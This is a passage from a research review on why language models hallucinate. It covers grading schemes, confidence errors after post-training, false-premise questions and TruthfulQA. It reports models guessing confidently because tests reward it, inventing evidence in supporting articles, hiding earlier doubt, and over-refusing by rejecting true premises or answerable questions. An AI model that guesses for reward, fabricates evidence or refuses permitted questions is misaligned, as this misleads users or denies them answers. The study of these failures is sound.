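Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine used this all-or-nothing grading. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but its grading instructions could still favour an answer containing made-up facts. All-or-nothing grading favoured guessing on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because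 it often declined to answer.

One proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and when t is 0.9, it loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. The table gives the average score from answering at three levels of confidence, if the confidence is accurate.

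| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under the general rule for accepting an answer, one that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving at the lower penalty but not at the higher one.

Researchers have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that test instructions should include the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that developers should apply it to the tests they already care about rather than to separate tests of hallucination.

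The researchers tested the rule on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the stated rule, it scored higher than plain answering for every model and every penalty. When there was no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

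The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the extra check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score means that more than 25% of the attempted answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9. The experiment shows that the grading rule changes which method looks best. It did not include training under the new rule, so it doesn't show how much such training would reduce false answers.

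### What the argument leaves unexplained

Kalai and colleagues explain why models give false answers, but not why models give them with high confidence. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, a calibrated base model should give each possible date a probability well below 1%. It would still produce a wrong date, but the user could tell from the low probability that the answer was unreliable. Of the answers the model gave with a probability of 95% or more, at most about 5% should be wrong.

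Tests that reward guessing do not require a model to express confidence, because a right answer earns the same point whether the model reports 10% confidence or 99%.

If a developer uses all-or-nothing scoring as a reward during training, the model can learn to give its leading answer a higher probability than it should. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and these match their real chances of being right. If it draws its answer from these probabilities, it will be right 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. If it always gives the leading answer, it will be right 40% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of the leading answer toward 100%, although its chance of being right is still 40%. Training on text prediction doesn't have this effect, because a model predicts best when its probabilities match the real frequencies.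 In practice, developers often limit how far post-training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect of the reward.

The base model of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The models always chose the most probable next token. The researchers counted an answer as confident if its probability, averaged over its tokens, was at least 95%.

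Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. It also increased the number of confident correct answers, so the table includes the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, before → after | Confident correct answers, before → after | Errors among confident answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 2,378 → 4,133 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
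| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 1,885 → 5,140 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 1,406 → 4,996 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 1,690 → 4,766 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 2,727 → 6,727 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Before post-training, Mistral-7B gave 2,475 confident answers, of which 97 (4%) were wrong. Afterwards it gave 5,499, of which 1,366 (25%) were wrong. The number of confident errors rose 14-fold, partly because the model gave 2.2 times as many confident answers and partly because each one was about six times as likely to be wrong. Across the five models, this likelihood rose by a factor of three to ten.

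As the theory predicts, fewer than 5% of the base models' confident answers were wrong, so their high answer probabilities were justified. After post-training, answers with a probability of 95% or more had an error rate of 10% to 26%.

Some of the mistakes are on well-known subjects. Mistral-7B gave Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* (answer probability 99.2%). Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon, not Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan (98.7%), and placed the Battle of Waterloo in France (98.9%) instead of what is now Belgium. Huang and colleagues examined a sample of 500 confident errors and found that in 44% the model gave something closely related to the right answer, and in another 32% it gave a more typical or famous example.

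The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A program graded the answers by looking for any accepted form of the right answer. Two people checked the same 500 confident errors and confirmed 493 of them, so few of the counted errors were correct answers in an unexpected form. But they did not check the answers marked right, and the program could have accepted a wrong reply that contained the right name.

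The study's figures are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, accuracy falls after post-training in all five pairs, for example from 52% to 42% for Mistral-7B. In a separate breakdown by question set, accuracy rises, and Qwen3-8B's confident errors increase from 92 to 924, compared with 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison. In the breakdown, the share of confident answers that are wrong rises from 1% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and from 1% to 15% for Mistral-7B. Both sets of figures show a large increase in this share, but its value after post-training differs between them by a factor of up to three.

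All ten models are small by current standards, with 7 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leading models are much larger and have gone through different post-training. Some newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5, state their confidence accurately on trivia questions, so a model can have this ability after post-training.

### The chat format and the changed weights

Post-training changes a model's weights and teaches it to expect a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Huang and colleagues tested whether the changed weights or the chat format raises confidence by giving three post-trained models the same questions in the chat format and as plain text.

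| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Even without the chat format, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the format cannot explain the whole difference.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase, but the counts do not clearly support this. With plain text, Mistral-7B makes 801 of its 1,567 additional errors, or 51%. The figure is 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The base models' prompts also included two worked examples before each question, while the plain-text prompts for the post-trained models included none.

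*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared base and post-trained models more cleanly, by giving both identical plain prompts. It tested six pairs of models with up to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without matching names. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with plain text and 0.22 with the chat format. On this evidence, the changed weights cause most of the increase in calibration error and the chat format adds a little. Calibration worsened even though post-training raised accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. The error of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose less than most, from 0.06 to 0.11.

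### The effect of each stage of training

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B, on all 22,267 questions at each of these stages.

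| Stage | Confident errors | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After example answers | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 621 | 12% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so a change in length does not explain the increase.

In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on example answers, then rose to 655 after preference training. The fall is probably due to how confidence was measured. The model had begun to reply in whole sentences, and the less predictable words around a name lowered the average probability. When the threshold was lowered to 80%, the model trained on example answers made 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

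Huang and colleagues blame a feature of direct preference optimization, a common method of preference training. Let Δ be how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and let β be a constant that the developer sets. The method minimizes

loss = ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The loss is 0.69 when βΔ is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. Widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss a little more, but never to zero. Even if the model doesn't know the fact, training can lower the loss by making the model surer of one answer.

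However, the pressure weakens quickly as the gap grows, and one pass of preference training on 3,000 pairs raised Mistral-7B's confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,630. The explanation fits long training better than short training. Another possible cause is reward models, programs that score answers during training in place of people. Earlier work by Leng and colleagues found that these models often give higher scores to confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct.

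### Where the confidence arises

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mistral-7B has 32. Huang and colleagues converted the model's internal activity after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They then measured the gap between the two highest scores.

In confident answers, the gap between the top two tokens stayed near zero for about the first 85% of the layers, then rose above 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the next one. The pattern was the same for confident correct answers and for the base model's few confident errors. These models therefore reach any confident answer through this late rise, and post-training makes it happen for many more false answers.

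Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. On PopQA, 21% of the post-trained Mistral-7B's confident answers were wrong, compared with 9% on TriviaQA. Facts about obscure subjects are the most likely to appear only once in the training text, so the model doesn't learn them from text prediction, and post-training then makes its guesses look like knowledge.

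The models also tend to repeat their false answers. When the researchers drew ten more samples at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the confident errors came back as the same false answer, so repeated sampling would miss many of them. At a temperature of 1, the figure for Mistral-7B fell to 44%.

### A partial remedy

Huang and colleagues changed preference training so that it stops rewarding a wider gap past a limit, which is lower for questions on which the original model was uncertain. They trained Mistral-7B with and without this limit for up to ten passes over the same data, starting from a post-trained version that made 1,615 confident errors.

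| Passes over the data | Ordinary training, confident errors | With the limit, confident errors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

Most of the 35.3% reduction consists of errors that prolonged preference training would have added without the limit. After eight passes with the limit, the model made only 56 fewer confident errors than at the start, a 3.5% drop, so nearly all of the harm from earlier post-training remained. The limit kept accuracy at about 48%, while ordinary training reduced it to 44% after eight passes. Calibration still worsened with the limit, as expected calibration error rose from 0.28 after one pass to 0.36 after ten.

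Instructions can remove more errors, but they also remove many correct answers. When Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it dropped or corrected 75% of a sample of its confident errors. It also lost 35% of the confident answers that had been right.

### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

Models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when the chat format marks it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured this effect by placing each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then having the model rate how likely the option was to be correct. The question and the option were the same in both cases.

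The model's average confidence in its own answers differed from its average confidence in the user's by 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the token "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when they asked for a label from "very low" to "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. A difference also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without listed options.

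Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. That would often be reasonable, since a model is more likely to give an answer it finds probable. But here the researchers had chosen the options themselves, including the three wrong ones, so an answer wasn't more likely to be right because it was presented as the model's own. The result also contradicts a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would have made the models surer of the user's answers.

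To apply the finding without retraining, a user can paste a model's answer into a new message as if it were their own and ask how likely the answer is to be right. This improved calibration in the open models, but the totals above 100% show that the ratings are still too high.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and long reasoning can make the answer look well founded. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they made the model answer immediately, several times over, and recorded how often the early answers matched the final one.

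If the match rises gradually, the reasoning is probably helping to produce the answer. If it is high from the start, the answer was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning, a pattern called premature confidence.

They ran the test on two models with 32 billion parameters and had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for flaws in the reasoning. On a set of common-sense questions, prematurely confident responses had 0.47 flaws each on average and the others had 0.17. The relative differences were much smaller on graduate-level science questions (2.78 against 2.50) and on multi-step reasoning problems (1.14 against 1.05).

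On an easy question, a model may reach the correct answer at once and write the reasoning only because the prompt requires it. But Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence was linked to flawed reasoning, even among correct answers. On the common-sense questions, with a slightly different cutoff, 12.5% of the prematurely confident correct responses contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of other correct responses.

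The flaw counts also depend on o3-mini's judgment, which can be questionable. In one example, the model had to choose the idea a man would *not* like. It reasoned that he would probably favour "control model" and answered "manual". The researchers count this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but it seems consistent with it.

Training that rewards only the final answer can make the problem worse. Gai and colleagues trained a small model this way on arithmetic puzzles, and at some points it stopped writing out its reasoning. When they told one such version to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, with 169 flaws in its explanations. A version that had kept reasoning at length solved 98, with 2 flaws in its explanations. Premature confidence also appeared before any such training, and it was more common in a base model with 8 billion parameters than in smaller ones from the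 same family.

The researchers then changed the reward to favour responses in which the right answer emerges gradually. On a harder set of puzzles, accuracy rose from 19% to 61%. Part of the gain came from rewarding partial progress on puzzles the model failed. When they removed that part by applying the new reward only to correct responses, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points.

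## Questions that rest on a false premise

A presupposition is something a person takes for granted when asking a question. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" presupposes that she won three, but she won two. A presupposition usually remains when a sentence is negated, so "Her third prize was for chemistry" and "Her third prize was not for chemistry" both presuppose a third prize. Words such as "third", "again" and "stopped" often carry presuppositions. So does "why", because asking why something happens presupposes that it does.

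A false premise is one of several reasons not to answer a question directly.

| Problem | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won two |
| Invented entity | What does a high level of serum neurostatin mean? | There is no known test of that name |
| Unanswerable question | Which of these paintings is more beautiful, given only their sizes? | The sizes cannot settle that |
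| Incoherent question | How much of the change in our profits comes from the font weight of our invoices, and how much from the colours of our dashboards? | Neither is a sensible explanation of profits |

The invented blood test comes from a medical study covered in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, and the question about invoices is adapted from one quoted by AI Productivity. The example about paintings comes from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which gave each model a question with one or more documents. The model had to either answer or give a code for its reason for refusing, such as a false premise, missing information, ambiguity or contradiction. When there were several documents, even the best models gave the right reason less than half the time.

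### Why answer probability can stay high

A language model assigns probabilities to answers based on the question as written, including any false premise. After "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", a year is a likely answer, and 1911 is especially likely because she did win a prize that year. The model could instead put most of its probability on "She won only two", but models learn from what people write, and people who reply to questions usually accept the premise.

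The chance that a direct answer is right has two parts:

P(right) = P(premise is true) × P(right, if the premise is true).

At best, answer probability indicates how likely an answer is to be right if the question's premise is true. Suppose a premise has a 40% chance of being true and, if it is, the answer has a 95% chance of being right. The overall chance is 38%, but a user who sees only the 95% and accepts answers rated at least 90% would accept this one.

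### Two signals for two kinds of error

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a single confidence score can catch both wrong answers and questions that a model should not answer. Wagner gave five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, 240 or 300 questions each from the SelfAware dataset, half answerable and half unanswerable. The results fall into three groups: correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and unanswerable questions.

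Wagner compared two signals. The first, output confidence, combined the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. The second came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The table gives the AUROC range across the five models.

| Signal | Right answers against wrong ones | Answerable questions against unanswerable ones |
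|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Low output confidence was some indication that an answer was wrong, but little indication that a question was unanswerable. On a standardised scale, the smallest model's confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The last two are too close to tell apart reliably. The probe's answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it separated unanswerable questions from the rest but not right answers from wrong ones. Wagner describes these as two axes, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether the question has an answer.

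The second pattern might have arisen because Wagner trained the probe to put correct and wrong answers in the same class. To check, Wagner trained another probe without the wrong answers. It still grouped wrong answers with correct ones rather than with unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

In another control, a classifier given only which words appeared in each question, and nothing from any model, reached an AUROC of 0.87. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, unlike its answerable ones, so much of the probe's success could come from recognising the type of question.

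Asking the model directly whether it could answer correctly also worked for some models. The AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

Output confidence can also fall when a question is obviously strange. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real countries and about countries with made-up names. Output confidence was lower for the made-up names and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner tested only one model, but the result suggests that questions that look normal are the most dangerous.

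### Real questions with false premises

CREPE is a set of questions posted on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where users ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. Those with and without a false premise come from the same forum and nearby periods, so wording is a much weaker clue to which kind a question is than it is in SelfAware. Wagner gave each of the five models 500 questions of each kind and measured how well each signal distinguished them.

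| Signal | AUROC over the five models |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, after training a classifier on it | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| The question's words alone | 0.59 |
| Internal activity, by two methods | 0.69–0.78 |

Output confidence was close to useless for identifying questions with false premises. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound worked a little better, but they tended to rate almost every question as sound. On average, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions a 93% probability of being sound and gave questions with a false premise 84%.

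Internal activity was the best signal, but it was far weaker here than on SelfAware. Wagner set a threshold on it to keep the share of false-premise questions answered below 15%. The four models that passed a statistical check of this limit answered 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions in a final test, but they also answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

### Telling a model to check the premise

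An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to point out false assumptions. Wagner tried this on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. Without the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one needless correction, it said that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", which is false.

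The instruction made the model more willing to object but no better at judging when it should. Wagner then used the probe to choose the 35% of questions that looked most doubtful, and gave the instruction only with those. For comparison, Wagner also tried giving it with a random 35% of questions.

| When the model received the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises / sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises / sound questions challenged |
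|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Always | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| At random | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| When the probe found the question doubtful | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

The probe clearly helped, although less than the roughly threefold gain in precision that Wagner describes suggests. In this balanced sample, the share of Llama's challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, but the number of false premises it challenged fell by almost half.

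A model can be right to challenge a premise and still correct it wrongly. Under the constant instruction, a program that compares the meaning of two texts confirmed a correct challenge for 47% of Llama's false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's. The program missed some valid paraphrases, so the true figures may be higher.

### A policy with two thresholds

Since the two signals detect different errors, Wagner proposes a threshold for each. The model answers only if

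answerability score ≥ τ₁ and answer confidence ≥ τ₂.

Wagner chose the two thresholds on one part of the SelfAware data and tested them on another. The policy passed if the test showed, with 90% confidence, that the policy would answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of wrong answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it answered none of 41 unanswerable questions. If the true rate were above about 7%, it would answer none of the 41 less than 5% of the time.

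A third part of the data showed how many correct answers each policy kept. All four policies in the table passed the check on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Policy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Threshold on answer confidence | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Threshold on answerability | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| One threshold on a learned combination of the signals | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Using both signals was much better than using either one alone. The case for keeping two separate thresholds is weaker, because the learned combination kept one more correct answer. However, separate thresholds let a developer see which kind of error each one controls.

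The two-threshold policy passed on only one other model, Qwen2.5-14B, where it kept 8 of 17 correct answers. The detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also passed there, keeping 6 of the 17, although Wagner writes that no other policy did. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold policy passed 68 times on Llama and between 18 and 32 times on the three smallest models.

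The samples are small, and the limit is loose because it lets through half of all wrong answers. All five models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may judge their own questions better. Users of a commercial chatbot normally can't see its internal activity, so its developer would have to apply the policy.

### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 tests larger commercial models on 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, all written with real technical terms. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, notes some problem but still engages with the question, or accepts it as valid. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports that the share of replies clearly rejecting the question ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and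 reasoning setting.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

On this task, OpenAI's models improved from 12% (GPT-4o) to 48% (GPT-5.4), and Anthropic's from 43% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 91% (Sonnet 4.6). Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures don't describe the best ones available in December 2026.

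More reasoning did not reliably help models reject false premises, and in several model families it reduced pushback. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer. This explanation fits the wider pattern of training that rewards a final answer, but the comparison can't confirm it.

The scores depend on how the judges define success. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the scores mix a model's ability to detect nonsense with its tendency to refuse to engage. The judges might give only partial credit to a model that explained why fonts can't affect profits and then suggested a better analysis. The judges agree about 80% of the time, and one of them is also the top-scoring model. The test also contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected every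 question would score 100%.

A model's score on nonsense questions is a poor guide to how well it handles plausible false premises. A general understanding of business is enough to reject the question about invoice fonts, but rejecting the question about Curie's third prize requires knowing how many she won. In Wagner's results, Gemma 2 2B's output confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the invented countries but only 0.50 on CREPE.

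### Plausible claims and insistent users

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 plausible claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five test requests for each. The first was a neutral question. The second expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third expressed a firm one. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with evidence and citations.

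Six models answered once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with more reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. These figures are averages over all five kinds of request, including the neutral question, which has no false premise. On the most insistent kind, the models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims.

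Part of that increase may come from models following instructions. Someone who requests an article supporting a claim is asking for one side of the case, and a model can write that without getting any facts wrong. But in about 12% of the failures that the researchers read closely, the model invented evidence, almost always when asked for an article.

Reasoning also made the models take a side more often. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of these cases, it then made small mistakes as it gathered evidence and built on them until it reached a confident final answer that showed none of the earlier doubt.

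### Invented details in medical questions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether chatbots would accept invented medical details. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated disease, symptom or test, such as "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". Medical Economics (2025) reports that six models, given no special guidance, repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, depending on the model.

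The researchers then ran the cases again with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes the senior author, Eyal Klang, as saying that the warning cut the errors "nearly in half". Even if it had exactly halved every model's error rate, the rates would still be 25% to 41%. Every case contained a fabrication, so the experiment can't show how often the same warning would make a model doubt a real test or a rare disease.

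Accepting an invented detail does not always put a patient at risk. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented. Of the 500 responses, 449 (90%) contained at least one unsupported element, but only 65 (13%) contained an error that could change treatment, such as a detailed account of a protocol that doesn't exist. Most of the others had citations the researchers could not verify.

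The 13% depends on the researchers' definition of a serious error, which excluded invented protocols if the response expressed any doubt. The models also had a strong tendency to make serious errors on the same questions, so asking a second model would often have given false reassurance.

### Missed premises and needless challenges

Models could catch more false premises by challenging more questions, but most questions don't rest on a false premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared simply answering the question with a range of methods for detecting false premises. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones.

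Checking facts was the weak step. Wang and colleagues gave models the correct list of each question's presuppositions and asked whether each presupposition was true. The table shows results for a set of questions about cancer and a set built from simple facts in the database Wikidata.

| Model and questions | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, cancer | 97% | 22% |
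| Gemini 3 Flash, cancer | 93% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, cancer | 96% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, simple facts | 96% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, simple facts | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, simple facts | 94% | 76% |

The models seem to reject whatever they can't confirm. A high detection rate by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell false premises from true ones, since a model that called every premise false would catch all the false ones. *RefusalBench* found the same fault in another setting, where some models refused more than 60% of the questions they could have answered.

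To estimate how common false premises are, Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found them in about 13%. They then weighted each method's scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions.

Plain answering scored best. But a sample of 100 is small, and the true share of questions with a false premise could be from about 7% to 21%. It may also be higher in medicine or law, where many people who ask questions know little about the subject. The score for sound questions measures whether the model avoids a needless correction, not whether its answer is right. The formula also penalizes a missed false premise no more than a needless challenge.

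The balance changes if one error does more harm than the other. Let f be the share of questions with a false premise, c the share of those that a method challenges, and w the share of sound questions that it challenges needlessly. If a missed false premise does harm M and a needless challenge does harm N, the method is better than never challenging when

M / N > (1 − f) × w / (f × c).

Wagner's figures for Llama 3.1 8B give these minimum values of M / N:

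| Share of questions with a false premise | Always told to check the premise | Told to check only when the probe finds the question doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

When 13% of questions have false premises, the constant instruction is worthwhile only if a missed one does more than about five times as much harm as a needless challenge. It is better than the probe only if that ratio is above about nine. A tool that helps choose treatments might meet that standard, since an invented test result could harm a patient, while a needless challenge may take the doctor only a minute. A general chatbot probably would not, especially when its needless challenges are themselves false, like the one about Neosporin. These ratios assume that every challenge to a false premise corrects it properly. If only some do, a missed premise must do even more harm to justify the extra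 challenges.

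## Popular misconceptions and errors that repeat on every attempt

A model can be confidently wrong about a sound question if its training text often gives the wrong answer. A base model learns to predict what people write, and people write many false things.

Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences about how much of the brain people use. Of these, 70 give the popular but false figure of 10%, and 30 give the correct answer, all of it. A model that predicts this text well gives the false answer a probability of about 70%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 84%, and software that always picks the most probable answer will give the false one every time.

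A base model, which has had no post-training, can already put most of its probability on one wrong answer when that answer is a popular falsehood. If asked for a birthday it has never seen, it instead gives each possible date a low probability. Confident errors seem to be uncommon on ordinary trivia, since the base models that Huang and colleagues tested were rarely wrong when they were confident.

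### TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often models repeat common falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Nothing in particular happens to them, though the popular answer is that they get arthritis.

Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other tests. A likely reason is that a larger model predicts its training text more accurately, including the falsehoods in it.

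That result applies only to the models of its time. Recent models come close to the human score on the current version of the test, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). But the test has changed, and its scores are hard to interpret. In 2025, other researchers showed that a small classifier could score nearly as well as the best models on the original multiple-choice format without seeing the questions, by looking for the odd one out or for options that paraphrased each other. Lin and colleagues then released a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer.

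Namjoo and colleagues found that the wording of answers in the new version also hints at which ones are correct. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the wording, including the number of negations, the rate of hedging words and the length of the answer. Without access to the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. This makes sense because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

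A high score on TruthfulQA could therefore come from knowledge, clues in the wording, or both. The experiment shows that these clues exist, but not that any particular language model relies on them. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs with the strongest clues. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.53, close to chance.

### Psychological myths

Models do not simply copy popular belief. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) had four models label 50 statements as true or false. The statements, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality, came from a book that debunks them.

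| Who answered | Share of the 50 myths called true |
|---|---|
| Two groups of people, from an earlier study | 63% and 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% |

Koopman and Zuccon suggest that a model's answer depends on what people write about a claim, which can differ from what most people believe. Someone who believes that handwriting reveals personality may never write about it, while psychologists have written a good deal against the idea. Koopman and Zuccon could not check this explanation because most developers do not disclose their training data.

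The models could also explain why the myths they had accepted were false. When the researchers gave the models a model-written explanation of why each statement was a myth, three of the four rejected all 50 statements, and GPT-4o accepted 8%. Models generally accepted more myths when the request began with "I truly believe" and fewer when it began with "I'm very sceptical of".

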